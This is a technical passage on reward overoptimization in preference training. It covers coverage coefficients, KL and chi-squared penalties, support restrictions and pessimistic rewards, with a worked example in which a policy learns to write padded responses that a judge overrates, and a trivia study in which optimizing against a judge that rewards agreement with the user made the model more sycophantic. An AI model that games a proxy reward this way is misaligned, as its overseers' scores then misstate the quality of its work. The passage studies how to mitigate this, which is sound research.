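The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy never produces anything the training distribution excludes, and that $C(\pi)$ is finite. When all three parts of its bound are small, it rules out a large gap between measured and true performance, though the policy can still be bad.

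Scoring more prompts with the proxy reward reduces only the first part, the sampling error. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta = 0.1$ and a clipping threshold of 5, the sampling error is at most 0.044 with 95% confidence. Scoring a million prompts would reduce it by a factor of ten but would not change a reward-shift term of 0.31. Only more accurate labels, or labels on responses closer to what the policy now writes, can reduce that term.

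Tang and colleagues also separate changes in the prompts from changes in the policy. The overall coefficient is at most the prompt coefficient times the policy coefficient at its worst prompt. Suppose 10% of the labeled prompts and 50% of the training prompts are hard. The prompt coefficient is then $0.5^2/0.1 + 0.5^2/0.9 = 2.8$. If the policy coefficient is 8.5 on every prompt, the overall coefficient can reach 24, which would make 200 labels worth about 8. A team can easily lower the prompt coefficient by choosing which prompts to label, without changing the policy.

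### Low labeled error can accompany a ruined policy

Even a very small error on labeled data is no guarantee by itself. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which the policy initially writes a good response with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a bad one otherwise. The good response's true reward and judge's score are both 0, while a bad response has a true reward of −1 and a judge's score of $\gamma > 0$. On the policy's initial output, the judge's mean squared error is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2$, which is tiny when $\epsilon$ is tiny.

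With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$, the root-mean-square error is 0.063. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a bad response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so bad responses make up 96% of the output. If only one response in a million is bad before training, the labeled error falls to 0.002, but training at any $\beta$ below about 0.07 still makes most of the output bad.

They also tested this on trivia questions where the user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. The language model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and it was initially wrong 3.1% of the time. A judge instructed to reward agreement with the user served as the proxy. Optimizing against this judge with a $\beta$ of 0.25 in this notation raised the error rate to 37.7%. The correction replaced the judge's score with the true one wherever an answer had a label. After 256 labels on answers drawn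 from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels were for correct answers.

Both cases rely on a correction that does not generalize to unlabeled responses. A correction that generalized from one sycophantic answer to another would have needed fewer labels.

The same paper proves a bound on what the faulty correction costs. It compares the policy trained on the corrected proxy with the one that training on the true reward would give, and counts the KL penalty for both. In this notation, the loss is at most

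$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; B\; \operatorname{Var}_\mu(g)$$

where $B$ is the largest ratio to $\mu$ reached by either policy or by any policy trained on a mixture of the two rewards. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. The variance appears in place of the mean squared error because a constant error doesn't change the policy.

This bound is useful only when training changes the policy little. For the linear correction at $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.05 and the actual loss is 0.02. At $\beta = 0.02$, the actual loss is 0.29 and the bound is 3.2, which is uninformative because no two policies in the example can differ by more than 0.3 in true reward. A smaller $\beta$ loosens the bound by raising both $B$ and the factor in front.

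### Covering one policy or all of them

So far we have measured coverage for a policy that training has already produced, but before training, nobody knows which policy that will be. A theorem can instead require coverage of every candidate policy. For example, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning from old samples with automatically checked answers, takes its maximum ratio over all the randomness of training, including the final policy.

 

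*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* also requires the initial policy to give correct responses enough probability, because repeated reweighting can't promote a response that almost never appears.

Demanding coverage of every candidate is expensive. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the coverage coefficient exactly as $C(\pi)$ with $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and distinguish two kinds of guarantee:

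- Under **single-policy coverage**, the number of labels needed to do as well as some good policy $\pi^\star$ grows with $C(\pi^\star)$ alone.
- Under **all-policy coverage**, it grows with the largest $C(\pi)$ among all the policies that training could return.

In the worked example, a policy trained on the true reward at $\beta = 0.1$ writes almost no padded responses and has a $C(\pi)$ of 1.3, so the 200 labels count as 155 for judging it. The worst-covered policy writes only padded responses and has a $C(\pi)$ of $1/0.02 = 50$, so the same labels count as 4. The labels are therefore much more useful for recognizing the good policy than for ruling out the bad one.

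Plain maximization of a fitted reward needs all-policy coverage, because the policy can shift toward any response the reward overrates. A method with a single-policy guarantee has to discount the proxy where labels are few, so that it doesn't choose a poorly covered policy because of an error in the proxy. Theorists call this pessimism, and Huang and colleagues show that the usual KL penalty is too weak to provide it. They also show that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee if people's preferences don't come from a single underlying reward.

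Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a single-policy guarantee. Their method's shortfall against any comparison policy is at most of order $C_{\text{cov}}^2\sqrt{\mathcal{N}/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of human comparisons, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the complexity of the set of candidate reward models, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the comparisons cover that policy. They assume that the true reward belongs to the candidate set, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that every policy stays within the reference policy's support. The theorem rules out a large shortfall against a well-covered policy, but not against a better policy that the data barely cover.

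If the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, halving it takes four times the data. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, show that a KL penalty can reduce this to twice the data. They use a fixed dataset and study Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Their coverage condition bounds the maximum ratio only for the best policy under the KL-penalized objective.

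Without pessimism, their upper bound on the amount of data needed contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For a single step at $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. With pessimism, the bound has no exponential factor. Because these are only upper bounds, the amount of data actually needed without pessimism may be much lower. Both bounds also grow with the number of states times the number of actions, so they aren't useful for a language model, where every possible beginning of a text is a separate state.

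### Why shared support protects so little

A language model computes next-token probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so every such model assigns some probability to every possible response. Shared support therefore holds automatically when the reference policy produced the labeled responses. It can fail only through details such as a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens during label collection.

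The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratios multiply too. If the policy makes each token of a 500-token response 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is $1.05^{500}$, or about 40 billion. The average ratio, $C(\pi)$, grows in the same way. If each token contributed an independent factor of 1.01, $C(\pi)$ would be 145 over 500 tokens, and 200 labels would have an effective sample size of about one.

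A small KL divergence doesn't prevent this. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log C(\pi) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu), \qquad\text{or}\qquad C(\pi) \ge e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The KL divergence gives a lower bound on $C(\pi)$ but no upper bound. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the worked example, the bound is 3.2 and $C(\pi)$ is 8.5. The gap can be much larger. If a policy gives 10% of its output to a response that had a probability of one in a million, and keeps the other responses in their old proportions, the KL divergence is 1.06 nats, slightly less than in the worked example, but $C(\pi)$ is about 10,000.

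*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the maximum ratio, which can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. In its experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 44.9 nats from its reference after DPO on a summarization task with at most 53 tokens per summary. By the inequality above, the policy's coverage coefficient relative to that reference is at least $3\times10^{19}$.

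### What online and offline preference training require

Song and colleagues use coverage to explain why DPO and online RLHF behave differently, although both have the same ideal solution. DPO trains only on a fixed set of comparisons, while online RLHF samples from the policy as it changes and penalizes the KL divergence measured on those samples.

Suppose both methods learn the reward accurately on the reference policy's responses, with a small mean squared error. For DPO, this guarantees a good policy only if the reference policy covers every possible policy. The counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never writes the third. A DPO policy implies a reward through its log-ratio to the reference. If this implied reward is too low by 0.01 on each of the first two responses and $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities add up to $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% goes to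 the third response, about which the data contain no information. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, so the penalized objective is minus infinity.

The infinity comes from the penalty and a reference probability of exactly zero. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a real model would give the third response a tiny probability, and the penalized objective would be finite but could still be very bad. The theorem shows that accuracy on the reference distribution alone doesn't guarantee a good DPO policy. If the ratio never exceeds $B$ for any policy, DPO's shortfall is at most of order $B$ times the root-mean-square error.

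Online RLHF needs less coverage. If the reward model's outputs stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed $2R'/\beta$, so it is enough for the reference to cover the policies within that distance. The shortfall is then at most of order $B'$ times the root-mean-square error, where $B'$ is the largest ratio among those policies. The bound on the outputs is easy to enforce by clipping them.

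The weaker condition is still demanding. With scores up to 0.95 and $\beta = 0.1$, the permitted distance is 19 nats, and policies that far away can have huge ratios. Song and colleagues say they don't know whether online methods need this condition. They conjecture that covering only the best policy would not be enough for methods that rely on a KL penalty, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings.

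### Coverage of features

Reward models and corrections generalize because they depend on features that many responses share, so the labels don't need to cover whole responses. If they did, almost no preference training would work. The DPO policy with a coverage coefficient of at least $3\times10^{19}$ still won 42% of its summary comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Song and colleagues give a small example with three responses, whose features are $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. The true reward is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights 10 and 1. The ratings of the first two responses, 10 and 5.5, are enough to calculate both weights, so we can calculate that the third response's reward is 1 without labeling it.

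For a reward or correction that is linear in a feature vector $\phi$, the matching coverage coefficient is

$$C_\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\phi^\top \Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi\right], \qquad \Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\phi\phi^\top\right]$$

If the error $g$ is linear in $\phi$, the main bound holds with $C_\phi(\pi)$ in place of $C(\pi)$. $C_\phi(\pi)$ equals the number of features on the labeled distribution, and it is large when the policy combines features in directions where the labeled data hardly vary.

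Song and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. Both DPO and online training still raised the best response's probability. In a second test, they used 500 responses that shared no features and generated data for half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though the data gave no information about the quality of those responses.

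In the worked example, the linear correction has two features, a constant and the length. The term inside $C_\phi$ is 12 for padded responses of length 3. For a response of length 4, which nobody has labeled, the term is 29, whereas the ratio $\pi/\mu$ is infinite. If individual expert labels vary by 0.1 around the true reward, a line fitted to 200 labels has a standard error of 0.024 at length 3 and 0.038 at length 4, so by this measure the labels are ample.

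But the line misses the padded class by 0.342, fourteen times that standard error. Coverage in feature space limits only the error from having a finite number of labels, and only if the correction has the right form. Here the form is wrong, which causes most of the error.

Sorting responses into bins avoids assuming a linear relationship. The three classes in the worked example are bins of this kind, and $C(\pi)$ is easy to compute over them. Merging responses into bins can lower the coefficient but never raise it, so a large value proves poor coverage, but a small one doesn't rule it out. For example, if training makes medium-length responses sound more confident without changing their share, the judge's error on them can grow while the coefficient over length bins stays the same.

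### What a team can check

None of the following checks requires a new expert label.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $C(\pi)$ over whole responses | Sample from the policy and average $\pi/\mu$, using log-probabilities | A few extreme ratios dominate the average |
| Floor on $C(\pi)$ | Average the log-ratio and take $e$ to that power | Often far below the true value |
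| Labels per feature bin | Compare label counts with the policy's current output in each bin | Misses changes inside a bin |
| Effective sample size | $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$ over the labels, with $w_i = \pi/\mu$ | Looks too good when no labels fall in the new region |
| Maximum ratio | Derive it from the method; sampling can't establish it | Usually very loose |

To compute the ratio for one response, a team adds up its token log-probabilities under the current policy, subtracts the sum under the model that produced the labeled responses, and exponentiates the difference. Both models have to use the sampling settings that produced the text. If several models supplied the labeled responses, the denominator is the weighted average of their probabilities. If those responses came from a commercial model that doesn't expose log-probabilities, the team has to use bins instead.

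Bin counts are the most practical check for a known bias. In the worked example, they would reveal the shortage of labels on padded responses. A team should count prompts as well as responses. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models fitted to ratings of several responses per prompt. Part of its error bound shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, so 200 labels on 20 prompts may cover much less than 200 labels on 200 prompts.

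The effective sample size can be too high because it is calculated only from responses that have labels. In the worked example it is correctly 23, since the 200 labeled responses include four padded ones. If a team had 50 labels, with 36 on short responses, 14 on medium ones and none on padded ones, the formula would return 24, but the true value is $50/8.5$, or about 6. A team can detect this error by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1. Here it is 0.61, because the other 39% of the policy's output has no counterpart among the labels. The same error can occur with any method that reweights old labels, such as the one in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

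The exact KL-penalized solution makes a response at most $e^{S/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, where $S$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. With $S = 0.45$, this limit is 90 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 8,100 at $\beta = 0.05$, while the actual maxima in the worked example are 20 and 46. Training may not reach the exact solution, so the trained policy could exceed this limit.

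Best-of-n has a much better bound on the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The ratio never exceeds n, however long the response is, because a response can win only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. When ties are rare, $C(\pi)$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about n/2. With 200 labels from the same reference policy, best-of-4 leaves an effective sample size of 88, best-of-16 leaves 24, and best-of-64 leaves 6.

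Sampling from the current policy can't verify that the labels cover every reachable policy. A team can look for gaps in coverage by optimizing hard against the proxy in a disposable run with a very small $\beta$, then counting the labels in each bin the resulting policy reaches. An empty bin shows that coverage fails. Finding no empty bins is weaker evidence that coverage holds, because another run might reach different bins.

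### When a correction works without coverage

Coverage matters because labels in one region usually don't reveal the proxy's error in another. If a team already knows the form of the error, it needs only enough labels to fit the unknown constants.

When the mechanism behind an error is known, a correction can work regardless of which policy wrote the response. If a scoring program adds 0.05 for every citation, subtracting 0.05 per citation removes that bonus exactly, even for a response with a thousand citations. A judge's preference for whichever response comes first cancels when the team shows the judge both orders and averages the log-odds, provided the preference adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison.

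A learned judge's bias toward length has no such known mechanism. In the worked example, a straight line fits the errors on short and medium responses perfectly but fails on padded ones, so a good fit inside the labeled region is not evidence that the same form holds outside it.

Testing a correction's form takes far fewer labels than covering a region. The team writes or selects a few responses at the extreme end of the feature, gets expert labels for them, and compares the labels with the correction's prediction. Four padded responses are enough to reject the linear correction, because its prediction is off by 0.342, while the average of four labels has a standard error of 0.05 if individual labels have a standard deviation of 0.1. The test responses don't need to have the same mix as the policy's output, but they do need to resemble it in the ways that affect the judge. Li's coding judges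 made different errors on different agents' work, so extreme responses from an old policy may not reveal the judge's error on similar responses from a new one.

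## Keeping the policy inside the labeled region

A team whose labels don't cover the policy's output can collect new labels or limit how far the policy moves. Limiting the policy takes no expert time, and most training runs already do it with a KL penalty. The alternatives differ mainly in how steeply the penalty rises as the policy moves toward responses that the reference policy rarely produced.

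### What a KL penalty gives up

In the worked example, a policy that wrote only medium responses would have a true average of 0.60. Training on the uncorrected judge at $\beta = 0.3$ gives 52% short, 41% medium and 7% padded responses, with a true average of 0.527, barely above the starting 0.524. Tuning $\beta$ hardly helps, since the best value, about 0.37, reaches only 0.528.

This is because the exponential solution multiplies the odds of one response over another by a factor that grows with the difference in their scores. Medium responses outscore short ones by 0.20, and padded responses outscore medium ones by 0.25, so any $\beta$ raises the odds of padded over medium by a larger factor than the odds of medium over short.

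Early stopping ends training after a set number of steps or at a set KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, but the two can differ widely in the example. In the earlier calculation with exact policy gradients and no penalty, medium responses gain probability first. The true average peaks at about 0.59, when 94% of the output is medium and less than 3% is padded. The KL divergence at that point is 1.03 nats. The penalized solution at $\beta = 0.1$ has a similar divergence, 1.16 nats, but its true average is 0.466.

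It is hard to know when to stop from the judge's average alone, which is 0.70 and still rising when the true average peaks. The judge's average is also 0.70 for the KL-penalized solution at $\beta = 0.135$, where the true average is 0.50. Constrained PPO tries to find the proxy score at which overoptimization begins and keep the policy near it. When Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, with a larger reward model as the true reward, the proxy score stayed near its threshold but the true reward kept changing.

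### How a small KL can hide a large ratio

If a policy moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of its output onto responses with a total reference probability of $p$, it adds roughly

$$\varepsilon \log\frac{\varepsilon}{p} \;\text{ to the KL divergence, and }\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{p} \;\text{ to } C(\pi).$$

Making those responses a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9\,\varepsilon$ nats to the KL divergence but multiplies their contribution to $C(\pi)$ by a thousand.

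*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. With such a proxy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy and still be no better than the reference policy.

Suppose, for example, that errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Errors above one million then have probability $10^{-18}$. If the policy moves a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ of its output onto responses with such errors, its average proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000. The KL divergence is only 0.034 nats, less than in the mildest training run of the worked example, while $C(\pi)$ is about $10^{12}$. As $t$ grows, with $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the proxy reward goes to infinity and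 the KL divergence goes to zero.

Normally distributed errors don't allow this. Their $\log(1/p)$ grows like $t^2/2$, so larger errors require more KL per point of proxy reward, and the penalty limits how far the policy can exploit them. Kwa et al. measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Scores from a judge with a bounded scale can't have heavy tails. But the worked example has bounded scores too, so light tails alone don't make a KL penalty adequate.

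### Charging for coverage directly

Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the coverage coefficient itself:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, C(\pi)$$

$C(\pi) - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence, so this is a chi-squared penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r - \lambda}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio now grows linearly with the score, where under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For the uncorrected judge in the worked example, the solutions are as follows. (The two penalties have different units, so equal values of $\beta$ don't mean equal restraint.)

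| $\beta$ | Short | Medium | Long-padded | $C(\pi)$ | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 1.3 | 0.535 |
| 0.0325 | 0% | 86% | 14% | 3.6 | 0.558 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 6.3 | 0.510 |
| 0.0025 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0.300 |

Under this penalty, the best true average is 0.558, compared with 0.528 under a KL penalty. As long as every class keeps some probability, the true gain is exactly $\operatorname{Cov}(R, r)/(2\beta)$, with the covariance measured on the reference policy's responses. A proxy that correlates positively with the true reward therefore helps at first, however wrong it is about rare responses. Short responses disappear at $\beta = 0.0325$. Below that value, padded responses can become more common only by replacing medium ones, and the true average falls. The penalty delays the failure and allows more improvement first, but a small enough $\beta$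 still produces only padded responses.

### Why the chi-squared penalty has a single-policy guarantee

Let $\epsilon$ be the judge's root-mean-square error on the labeled distribution. By the main coverage bound, a policy can gain at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ from that error, and the penalty charges it $\beta\,C(\pi)$. The difference is never more than $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, whatever the policy. It follows that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for any comparison policy $\pi^\star$,

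$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R] \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)} + \beta\,C(\pi^\star) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

Only the comparison policy's coverage appears on the right-hand side, which makes this a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove a bound with the same three terms, where $\epsilon^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Their theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a set of candidate policies that includes the best one under their penalty. The argument fails for a KL penalty because $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ can grow much faster than the KL divergence, so the penalty doesn't offset what the policy gains from the error.

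An example with four kinds of response and $n$ comparisons illustrates the gap. A safe response is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$. Everything else is worth 0. With $n = 100$, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may assign a reward of 1 to the rare worthless response instead of the good one. At $\beta = 0.1$, a KL-penalized policy then produces that worthless response 60% of the time. Under the penalty in the paper's practical algorithm, that share can't exceed 5.5%.

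That algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the policy's implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

which corresponds to a chi-squared and a KL penalty together. If scores for a prompt span a range $S$, no response can become more than $1 + S/\beta$ times as likely as before. For the worked example at $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is 5.5, compared with 90 under a KL penalty alone.

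Huang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a summarization task with a policy of about one billion parameters. They measured win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Win rate, chi-squared | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

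At the standard setting (first row), the difference is within the noise. The new penalty helps by reducing the damage from a poor choice of $\beta$ or too much training, so a team that already tunes DPO carefully may gain little.

The guarantee also doesn't include a method for setting $\beta$. The best value depends on $C(\pi^\star)$, and according to the paper, it's unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. The bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is small, and collecting more labels reduces $\epsilon$ only if training on them can remove the reward model's bias. For the uncorrected judge, $\epsilon$ is 0.106. Even with the best $\beta$, the bound on the shortfall against a policy that writes only medium responses is 0.40, more than the range of true rewards.

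### Setting the penalty from a correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive the strength of the penalty from a quantity that a team can estimate before training, the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. With $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards on those responses, their theorem is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,(C(\pi)-1)}\right)$$

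If the right side is positive, the policy has improved on the reference policy, even though nobody has measured the true reward of its new responses. Maximizing the right side means training on the proxy with a penalty of $\sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$. The reference policy makes the right side zero, so the exact solution can't be worse than the reference policy, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be better.

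In the worked example, $\rho$ is 0.39 and $\sigma_r$ is 0.105, so the penalty's weight is 0.097. The solution has 85% medium and 15% padded responses. Its true average is 0.556, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.542. This is close to the best that a chi-squared penalty can do here, and it requires no search over $\beta$.

But the estimate of $\rho$ depends heavily on the four labels on padded responses. A sample of 50 labels would include no padded responses about a third of the time. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the method would recommend a penalty of zero even though the labels had missed the problem.

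For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions they reach. Small changes in each action can compound into very different situations. In their simulator of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had an action distribution similar to the reference policy's, but it took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing action distributions.

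The penalties were tested in four realistic settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
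| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered more than switching it from KL to chi-squared. In the glucose setting, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. In the language-model setting, KL and chi-squared differed by 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The comparison also relies on choosing each penalty's strength by the true reward, which a team can't observe in practice.

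Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but consider every reward function that has it. They train the policy that does best when the true reward is the worst of these functions. If $a$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in units of $\sigma_r$, the problem reduces to

$$\max_\pi \; \rho\,a - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{C(\pi) - 1 - a^2}$$

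The new term, $a^2$, removes from the penalty the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy linearly, because the correlation already determines how much true reward that part brings. In the worked example, the solution is the policy with 86% medium and 14% padded responses, and its average true reward is 0.558. Every reward function with the assumed correlation, mean and variance gives this policy the same average, so its worst-case average equals its actual average.

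In experiments that included the same four settings, this method had better worst-case rewards than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected since it optimizes that measure directly, and stayed competitive on true reward. Both methods estimate the ratio between occupancy measures with a second network, and the study found that the original training schedule left that network undertrained. The penalty could then be too small when the policy entered situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network longer reduced this problem.

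A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its worst-case weights show which features the policy is most likely to exploit, so a team can use them to revise the proxy. The variant's advantage declined when the true reward depended on features missing from that sum.

### Forbidding unsupported responses

KL and chi-squared penalties charge for every departure from the reference policy, including harmless ones. Dai and colleagues instead try to leave the policy free inside the region where the reward model has training data and keep it from going outside. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, works token by token. They give the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in its own training responses. A token is supported if this predicted distribution, written $\mu(a\mid s)$, gives it positive probability after the text so far.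 (In practice, a threshold has to stand in for zero.)

The method then changes how training estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of writing token $a$ after text $s$. The usual update, called a Bellman operator, adds the immediate reward to the expected value of what follows. The modified operator is

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s) > 0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

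where $s'$ is the text with $a$ added, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value any text could have. Unsupported tokens always look like the worst choice, so training moves away from them. Once the policy writes only supported tokens, the values of those tokens are the same as under the ordinary update. Dai and colleagues prove that, under exact updates, the policy improves steadily until it is the best supported policy, as measured by the proxy reward.

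A test of whether support marks the region where a reward model is reliable paired responses from throughout training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the larger "gold" reward model on 75.9% of pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained any unsupported ones. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training.

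A 7-billion-parameter policy was then trained against proxies of three sizes. With the new method, proxy and gold reward both rose throughout training, and the final gold reward was the highest of the six methods compared. Gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where the gold reward of policies trained with a KL penalty had already started to fall. This is good evidence that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of whether a policy has left the labeled region, although a model again supplied the gold reward.

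A support restriction can fail to exclude padded responses, as the worked example shows. They make up 2% of the reference policy's output and have four labels, so they count as supported. They also have the highest proxy score, so with no other penalty the policy would end up writing only padded responses. A threshold above 2% would exclude them and leave medium responses as the best choice, with a true average of 0.60, but a team would have to know where to set it. Padding is even harder to exclude at the token level, because it usually consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order.

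### Subtracting the uncertainty

The simplest way to be pessimistic about responses with few labels is to use the lower end of a confidence interval as the reward. If expert labels within a class have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error for a class with $m$ labels is $0.25/\sqrt{m}$. We subtract two standard errors from the scores given by the linear length correction.

| Class | Corrected score | Labels | Two standard errors | Pessimistic score |
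|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.510 | 140 | 0.042 | 0.468 |
| Medium | 0.551 | 56 | 0.067 | 0.484 |
| Long-padded | 0.642 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.392 |

With the deduction, medium responses now rank first. At a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, the true average is 0.548, compared with 0.344 for the same correction without the deduction. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.005$ now raises the true average to 0.592.

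Success depends on the size of the deduction. If the labels had a standard deviation below about 0.125, padded responses would still rank first. If it were above 0.42, short responses would rank first, and the policy would lose the real advantage of medium ones. The pessimistic score for padded responses, 0.392, is above their true reward of 0.30, so it isn't a valid lower bound. Standard errors account for noise in the labels but not for the error from giving the correction the wrong form.

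Counting labels by class for whole responses requires choosing the classes first. An older approach estimates uncertainty from disagreement among models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and used either the lowest of their scores or a score reduced according to their variance. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that these ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can all overrate the same responses. Reward models trained on the same preference data tend to learn the same shortcut. If four models gave padded responses 0.90, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00, even the lowest score would be higher than the 0.70 for medium responses.

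Later tests gave similar results. Dai and colleagues ran both versions with four reward models and still saw overoptimization. In the language-model experiment by Liu, Sun and Zheng, using an ensemble raised the true reward only slightly above the reference policy's.

### A supervised loss as an adversary

Pessimism doesn't require an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues train the policy against an adversarial reward model, which learns to give the policy low rewards while still predicting the recorded preferences. Lowering a response's reward makes those predictions worse only if the data contain evidence that the response is good. The policy therefore can't rely on high rewards in regions without labels.

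Solving this contest directly would be impractical for a language model. Under certain conditions, however, it has the same solution as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The second term, weighted by $\eta$, is an ordinary supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate baseline responses, usually the preferred responses in the dataset.

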